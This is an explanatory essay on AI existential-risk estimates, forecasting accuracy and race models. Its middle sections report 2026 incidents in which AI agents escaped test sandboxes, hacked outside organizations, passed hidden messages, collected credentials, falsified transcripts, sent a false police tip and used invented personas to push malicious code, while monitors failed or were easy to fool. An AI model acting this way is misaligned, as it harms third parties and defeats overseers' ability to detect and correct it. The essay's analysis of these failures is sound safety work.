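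The organizers' question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The sample matters more, because people who think extinction is very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it, and the summit's organizers had no reason to invite them. The 25 percent figure reflects the views of leaders in this field and would be misleading as an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

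*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent before it began, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked nearly the same question. The wording and date differed slightly, but the study suggests that much of the gap came from the kind of person who goes to such an event.

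Some of the most prominent builders also give risk estimates well above the typical researcher's. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) puts Elon Musk's estimate at around 20 percent and Dario Amodei's at 10 to 25 percent, though Amodei's is for a catastrophic outcome, not necessarily extinction. According to Klainerman, Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70 percent risk of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Yann LeCun said such a disaster was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent but said that anyone who gives a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

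### Experts and skilled forecasters

Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In a tournament from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could win money for being accurate or persuasive. The table gives their median forecasts for AI.

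| Disaster caused by AI before 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and that few people changed their minds. One possible reason for the gap, raised in a comment on the announcement, is that about 42 percent of the tournament's experts but only 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously.

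The superforecasters have a good record, but it covers events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Neither group's record justifies dismissing the other's estimate, but their shared mistake is a reason to treat the superforecasters' lower figure with care, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

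The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The groups remained far apart even though the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical worried participant spent 31, and both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well.

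The worried group and the skeptics agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group had in mind the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045, and the skeptics 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 and 30 percent. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

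More recent forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about disasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These are the experts' median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

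| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By these estimates, the danger this century is five times as great if AI advances quickly. Forecasters on both sides of the debate said this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt. An AI company that hurries because it fears its rivals may therefore add to a risk that its own field recognizes.

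The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. Superforecasters expect AI to do serious harm, but doubt that it will cause human extinction.

Forecasts by users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are closer to those of the experts in the 2022 tournament. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that as of March 2026 these users gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

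### Fear of AI and trust in one's own AI

Anyone who gives AI a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity does not trust AI in general, but may still trust the AI they work on. Suppose five companies are building AI systems whose risks are independent. One researcher thinks each company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Another thinks her own company's system is perfectly safe and each of the other four has a 1.25 percent chance. Both should put the total risk at about 4.9 percent, but only the second has the attitude Harari describes.

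The same problem affects the high estimates from company leaders. *The Economics of p(doom)* observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build AI. They may be willing to run that risk with their own systems, or they may think that most of it comes from other people's systems, in which case a high estimate would be a reason to stay in the race. A single number for all of AI doesn't show which explanation is right. It also combines the risk of people losing control of AI with the risk of someone using an obedient AI to do terrible things, and only the first concerns whether the AI itself can be trusted.

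In one question of the AI Impacts survey, participants chose the speed of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not let rivals get ahead. About 35 percent wanted slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. The developers Harari met told him that it would be best to go more carefully if only their competitors would too, but most of the researchers in this survey did not want to slow down even if everyone else did.

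Those answers are from 2023, and most of the respondents were probably not competing with anyone. The employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 took a very different view. But the 2023 answers are a reason not to assume that only competition keeps people from slowing down, since some may simply want the benefits sooner.

Only 20 percent of the 2023 participants thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices. Builders, unlike users, can look inside a model. Still, a builder who trusts a system because they can inspect it is more optimistic about inspection than most of the field was, at least about what ordinary users will be able to learn.

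### A survey that could test Harari's claim

An outside organization could ask staff at several frontier AI companies, including executives, what Zhang and colleagues' survey of trust in institutions left out. The first question would be about each company by name:

*Suppose this company is the first to build an AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. How likely is it that people permanently lose control of that system within five years?*

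Everyone would answer for their own employer and for each competitor, in random order. They would then answer a question about restraint:

*Suppose your company stopped training more capable models for a year. How likely is it that this competitor would stop within three months?*

People with both attitudes Harari describes would give low answers to the first question for their own company and to the second for its rivals. Asking the second question again, this time supposing that every company had inspectors, would show how much an agreement could reduce the distrust.

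A low answer for one's own company would not be evidence of bias, because some companies may really be safer. Bias would become visible when staff at different companies rated the same systems. Suppose the average answers to the first question were these:

| Who answers | Risk from company A's AI | Risk from company B's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at A | 2% | 6% |
| Staff at B | 6% | 2% |

Staff at A and B each think their own system is three times safer than the other's, and they can't both be right. If staff at B had agreed that A's risk was 2 percent and their own was 6 percent, there would be no sign of favoritism, and there would be good reason to ask what A was doing better.

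The organizers would need to invite a random sample of each company's staff, because an open invitation would attract the people with the strongest feelings. They would also have to convince staff that their employers could not identify them, which would be harder after the dismissals at OpenAI. Half the participants could answer in percentages and half in odds, to check whether the format affected builders' answers as much as it did the public's.

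Nobody could check the answers about superintelligence for years, so the survey should also ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as whether outside evaluators will catch each company's next model evading its monitoring. The organizers could then compare the forecasts with the evaluators' findings and see whether people were more accurate about their own company's model or about their competitors' models.

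## Have builders' expectations of their own systems been accurate?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. The companies had thought these models were cut off from the internet. Both already knew that their models sometimes broke rules to finish a task, but they misjudged whether particular safeguards would hold and how soon they would notice a failure.

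Builders seldom attach a probability to what they expect, which makes them harder to grade than a weather forecaster.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For events that either happen or don't, the formula is:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

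Suppose a company releases ten models and says each time that there is a 90 percent chance that outside testers will find no serious new fault in the first month. If it is right about nine of the ten, it is well calibrated and gets a good score:

(9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09

If it is right about only six, it scores 0.33, worse than if it had said 50 percent every time. If it had said 60 percent every time, it would have scored 0.24 and been perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which models to release. To do much better, it would have to be more confident about the six good models than about the four bad ones.

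The formula cannot identify the best forecaster of a catastrophe that has never happened. If three builders put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 0.1 percent and zero, their scores after five years without one are 0.01, 0.000001 and 0, so the builder who said zero ranks first. Yet even if the true risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 59 percent. The ranking would change only after a catastrophe, when it would be too late to use it. Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction have the same problem.

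Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to check. In September, Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. His forecast has a deadline, but it is about what a swarm could do, so he may still have been right even if no takeover has happened by September 2027.

That leaves smaller expectations, such as whether a tool will save time or a test environment will stay sealed. If builders often misjudge these, we have a reason to doubt their confidence about harder questions, though builders who judge them well could still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

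### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 provides the clearest measurement of a mistaken expectation about AI. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

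For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they expected to need 76 minutes with it but needed 119. Afterward, they still believed they had needed only 80.

These programmers used the tools but did not build them, so they had no company to defend and no creator's pride in the model. The trial therefore did not directly test whether builders overrate their own AI. It does show that it is hard to judge by feel how AI affects your own work, which builders also have to do when they estimate how much their models speed up research. Technical knowledge is unlikely to solve the problem, since machine learning experts asked by METR to predict the result expected a time saving of 38 percent.

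In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up to the trial that had found a slowdown, with 57 programmers and newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers now refused to do some tasks without AI. In the first trial, the programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and they felt faster even while it was slowing them down. Their forecast was badly wrong then, but may have been roughly right a year later.

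### OpenAI's sealed test environment

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well the model can break into computers, to learn what safeguards to add. It runs these tests in sandboxes, virtual computers isolated from the outside world. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox involved in July's incident. It had also left off some of the safeguards that protect customers, to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, were not running on these tests.

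It is hard to find a public statement from before July in which OpenAI said how likely a breakout was. But it left the monitors off, which it would hardly have done if it had seen a serious chance of its agents attacking strangers.

The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass their test. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. None of this improved their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

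OpenAI had warnings before the incident, according to its technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were passing messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new way to exchange messages.

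The alarm of 27 June matters most for judging OpenAI's expectations, because that safeguard worked. People saw the warning, understood roughly what the agents were doing and decided to let them continue. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* also could have stepped in but saw no reason to. When the service failed in July, the leaders handling the outage did not understand why the messages mattered, although colleagues had seen some of them weeks before.

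OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If that is right, ordinary customers face a much smaller risk than the incident suggests.

But the first claim is a new expectation about a safeguard, and OpenAI tested it on a case it had already learned from. It had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognize this kind of behavior. Makers of medical prediction models get overly favorable results in much the same way when they test the models on the data they used to build them. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, which could mislead a monitor that relies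 on them.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research had three people on site for a total of six days. They looked mainly at one week in July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR also says that it didn't want to scare companies away from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions. It stands by its findings and praises OpenAI for sharing far more data than the company first planned.

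### Anthropic looks through its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened to it. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An outside partner had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions to Claude described a simulation without internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organizations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them.

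The first review missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI search to get through the transcripts quickly, and that the search missed a whole group of tests with internet access, where the break-in occurred. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing files for METR.

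Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four in 481 million would be a misleading rate because the model probably had no way to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. The review also relied, again, on Claude to judge Claude's behavior.

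Anthropic expected the partner's test environment to be sealed and did not plan well for the possibility that it wasn't. The company concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. It should also have set explicit limits in the instructions, checked that the sandbox was sealed and monitored the models in real time.

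On 9 October, a month after the big search, Anthropic reported more cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For instance, it had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and rated the cases as much less severe than the break-ins. In September it had said only that it had found nothing else as serious, so the new cases do not contradict that statement. Still, a reader of the September report could easily have concluded that the search had found everything worth knowing.

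On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no one had forwarded it to them. According to The Business Times, the police called it unacceptable that detecting and reporting the tip took more than two months.

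The false tip did little harm. Nothing crashed and nobody complained, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long. A builder who learns about failures mainly from their consequences will discover the least disruptive ones last.

### Mythos 5 in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the most troubling behavior by a Claude model. Its test deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model took action that the task did not call for against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

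In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and made up several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic had given some warning of this. It blames its models' conduct in these incidents partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, both of which it says it had described in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. But it had also reported progress. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that that model's most severe incidents all involved early versions, before the most effective changes to training. This suggests Anthropic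 thought it knew how to reduce the problem, though it didn't promise that the problem was gone. A later model in the same family then deceived strangers on the open internet.

UK AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

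Builders may form inaccurate expectations if they judge a model's values by asking it what it would do, or whether a given act is wrong. Mythos 5 could answer such questions well and then act against its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, so the weakness is not unique to Anthropic's training.

Anthropic found that its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often in a simulated version of one of its own July incidents, though still at "concerning rates". Both models took these actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how either would behave with a real target.

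UK AISI also misjudged the danger. It had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had not built real-time monitoring for the test. The institute had not made Mythos 5 and had no product to sell, yet like OpenAI and Anthropic, it kept precautions that suited weaker models when it moved to stronger ones. Creator bias may have made things worse at the companies, but it isn't needed to explain what went wrong.

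### How long it took anyone to notice

A builder who expects to keep control of a system also expects to notice trouble in time. The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of that second expectation.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July |
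| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Mythos 5 targeted strangers during a British test | 25–28 July | UK AISI, on 28 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October |

UK AISI was by far the quickest to contain its incident, doing so within about an hour of discovering it. But its alert came from general security monitoring, which had picked up unusual traffic leaving its systems. OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came from general security monitoring. Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was searching old records for other problems. A monitor built to watch the model did not raise the alarm in any of these three cases.

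These delays mattered little because the models did limited damage. Eight days could be far too long with a more capable system. Anyone who says "we can always switch it off" should be able to say how many hours it would take someone to discover a reason to do so.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic concluded that two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse. Except for o3, every model from both companies tended to some degree to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed developers' rules well but were worse than o3 and o4-mini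 at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

If creator bias dominated builders' judgments, Anthropic should have ranked its own models first, and it did not. This is the closest thing on record to a test of whether builders favor their own AI, and it counts against the idea. It isn't decisive, because each company knew the other would read its report, and much of the scoring was automatic, which left less room for favoritism. Neither company published a forecast of how its own models would do, so nobody can say whether the results surprised them.

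The exercise showed that a rival's tests can reveal something a developer's own tests might miss, and that companies can trust each other with a limited inspection even if they don't trust each other to slow down.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was its first assessment of several companies at once. It covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and METR had access to the companies' best models and to unpublished information. The main conclusion, as given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. According to The Decoder, METR also documented dozens of cases in which agents had clearly gone against their developers' or users' intentions.

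In a 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while avoiding detection, and less reassurance about harms from one-off actions. This report is a poor match for METR's study, which looked at newer and more capable agents, and both assessments could have been right when they were made. But a year later, some models were keeping up unauthorized activity for days, so Anthropic's stronger reassurance held up less well than its weaker one.

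METR's own reassurance did not last long either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video recorded in mid-May, David Rein tested Anthropic's defenses from the inside and found that models there had very broad permissions, some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring, and the monitors were trivial to fool. But he also found the models "comically bad" at key steps, so they could not yet do meaningful damage. Two months after the recording, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure. Those were different agents at a different company, but the speed of the change is a reason not to rely on any assessment for long. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now lists a second assessment, for August to October 2026.

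Outsiders can assess only what a company shows them. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without first sending it to the institute, although it had sent earlier models. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the previous version had behaved badly when the institute tested it a few weeks before.

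### What the builders got right

The companies had predicted a fair amount of this. Researchers have known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI had put significant effort into finding and blocking them. Anthropic had written about the two faults it later blamed. Its 2025 report had been least reassuring about one-off harmful actions, a category that could reasonably include a false tip to the police.

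Builders deserve only partial credit for predicting a problem if they don't act on the prediction. OpenAI knew that its models cheated, but it still set them tasks that might be impossible and left the monitors off.

The companies also disclosed most of these problems themselves. OpenAI went public two days after its alert, although Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic had less to gain from disclosure, because none of its victims had noticed and it could probably have kept quiet about all four break-ins and the false tip for much longer. A company that only wanted to protect its confidence in its systems would not have searched 481 million transcripts for problems. These disclosures also distort the record a little, because the companies that search hardest and publish most will appear to have misjudged their systems most often,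 while a company that has reported nothing may only have searched less.

Some fears have not come true so far. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports a study in which none of four Claude models sabotaged safety research without prompting when it had the chance. Such sabotage would most undermine builders' plans to use AI to make AI safe. The study did not include Mythos 5. At Hugging Face, METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, which is far from wanting power for its own sake. However, OpenAI noticed that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Writers on AI risk had long predicted that systems with modest goals would do this.

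OpenAI quotes some agents that looked at what the others were doing, called it unethical and left. The 1,200 agents that found the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these tests, though many of the rest may never have come across it.

The builders also changed their minds, as people with well-calibrated beliefs should when surprised. OpenAI paused some training, and at the end of August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal tests. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that neither company is stopping.

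### One safeguard or the whole enterprise

The builders were overconfident about particular safeguards. OpenAI trusted a sandbox that its agents could leave, and Anthropic trusted a partner's setup it had not checked. Both believed they would know if something went wrong.

Wrong expectations about particular systems don't by themselves show that builders are overconfident in believing that careful developers can keep very capable AI safe. An engineer can be wrong about one valve and still be right that the plant is safe, if there are other valves. Amodei could say that the incidents support his view because developers found the faults while the damage was still small, they understood many of the causes, and their later models behaved better.

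The strength of that defense depends on how the errors combine. Suppose a dangerous model would have to get past three independent safeguards, and its builder thinks each would fail 1 time in 100. The builder would then estimate a 1 in a million chance that all three fail. If each really fails 1 time in 10, the true chance is 1 in 1,000, so a tenfold error about each safeguard becomes a thousandfold error about all three together. And if a single weakness can get a model past all three, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

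In July the safeguards were not independent, because OpenAI had turned off several of them for the same reason, to see what its models could do. The leaders who might have stepped in did not realize what the agents' messages meant. A builder could therefore be only moderately wrong about each part of a plan and still be far too confident in the plan as a whole.

It would also be a mistake to treat each failure as proof that no safeguard can work, because the tests ran with protections off and several involved tasks that may have had no honest solution. They show what models will do under bad conditions, but not how often models would behave this way under good ones, or whether anyone could maintain good conditions for a much more capable system.

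OpenAI has since committed to a procedure that would help to test its expectations. When one of its monitors raises the most severe kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the next serious incident ends with such a pause, OpenAI will have made a difficult and correct prediction about its own safeguards, but if the victim again notices first, it will have been wrong about them a second time.

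## When is it reasonable to race with one's own AI instead of trusting a rival to slow down?

A builder that doubts its own AI may still be right to race if a rival's victory would be dangerous enough. It has to compare the risk from its own system with the risk from the rival's, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that builders can misjudge even their own system's risk. A small model with invented numbers shows when such a mistake would change the decision.

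### A race against one rival

Suppose two companies are competing to build the first superintelligent AI, and one of them is sure to succeed. If the first company, the builder, races, it has a 60 percent chance of winning, but its haste leaves a 20 percent chance that its system causes a disaster. If it slows down while the rival carries on, its chance of winning falls to 30 percent and the risk from its system falls to 10 percent. Let q be the chance of disaster if the rival wins, either because the rival loses control of its AI or because it uses an obedient AI to do terrible harm. Then:

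total risk if the builder races = (0.6 × 0.2) + 0.4q = 0.12 + 0.4q

total risk if it slows down alone = (0.3 × 0.1) + 0.7q = 0.03 + 0.7q

The two totals are equal when q is 30 percent. Racing is safer if q is higher, and slowing down is safer if q is lower, even if the rival keeps going.

Racing is reasonable for the builder only if the rival's risk is above 30 percent. That is 10 points more than the 20 percent risk of the builder's own rushed system, because racing also makes the builder's system riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway.

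Now suppose the builder is overconfident and estimates its risks at 10 percent if it races and 5 percent if it slows down, half the true figures. It will put the threshold at 15 percent instead of 30. The table shows what happens if q is 20 percent.

| | Total risk if it races | Total risk if it slows down alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 20% | 17% |
| Builder's estimate | 14% | 15.5% |

The builder races, thinking this makes the world slightly safer, but raises the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points. A builder that judged its own risks correctly could make the same mistake by distrusting its rival too much, for example if it thought q was 35 percent. The two attitudes Harari describes both make racing more likely, so modest errors in each can together lead to this mistake. A builder that understated its own risks by a quarter would have a threshold of 22.5 percent, and would race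 if it thought q was 23 percent instead of 20.

The model counts every disaster as equally bad and leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. It also treats q as fixed, although a rival that sees the builder racing may take less care in order to keep up. If racing raised q by 5 percentage points, the builder should race only if q would otherwise be above about 37 percent.

### When the rival might slow down too

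So far the rival has raced whatever the builder did. Suppose instead that it might slow down, and that its victory would then carry a 30 percent risk instead of 40 percent. The builder has a 60 percent chance of winning if both slow down and an 80 percent chance if only the rival does. These are the total risks:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Builder slows down | 18% | 31% |
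| Builder races | 22% | 28% |

The builder is now safer doing whatever the rival does, whether that is slowing down or racing. The safest outcome is for both to slow down. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side would slow down if it were sure enough that the other would too.

If the rival races, the builder adds 3 points of risk by slowing down (31 instead of 28). If the rival slows down, the builder adds 4 points by racing (22 instead of 18). The builder should therefore slow down if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or about 43 percent.

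An overconfident builder sees a different game. If it again halves its own risks, it will calculate these totals:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Builder slows down | 15% | 29.5% |
| Builder races | 14% | 22% |

Racing now looks safer whatever the rival does, although both racing is still worse than both slowing down, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The margin in the left-hand column is only one point, and other numbers would give other results. But the example shows that trusting its own AI too much can lead a builder to break an agreement even when it fully expects the rival to keep it.

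### What race models add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

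Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team trims its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. However, the cut also adds risk in the 1 in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

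(*s* × *e*) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions when there are more teams, when the teams dislike one another more and when skill matters less.

The results are surprising when teams learn more. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

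| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead when that lead is less than 1, so a team 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Lower enmity makes the race safer, which supports Harari's advice to build trust between people first.

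This model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. Real builders don't know this, and a team that underestimated the danger would cut more corners. The model also assumes that the teams cannot make agreements with each other.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about agreements. They write about countries, mainly the United States and China. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if those assumptions are true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

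Other countries would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centers or chip factories before it was finished. Only a very sudden leap in ability could give one country such an advantage, and that is when methods of control are least likely to keep up. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over others, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

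A country that understood all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the same calculation as before, a country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. This figure is much lower than 43 percent because their payoffs make mutual restraint far better than any other outcome.

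Even a careful government could decide to race. Suppose the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with results it considers equally bad. A government that cares most about its country's survival would then build. But if the true risk of losing control were 25 percent, the same government should hold back.

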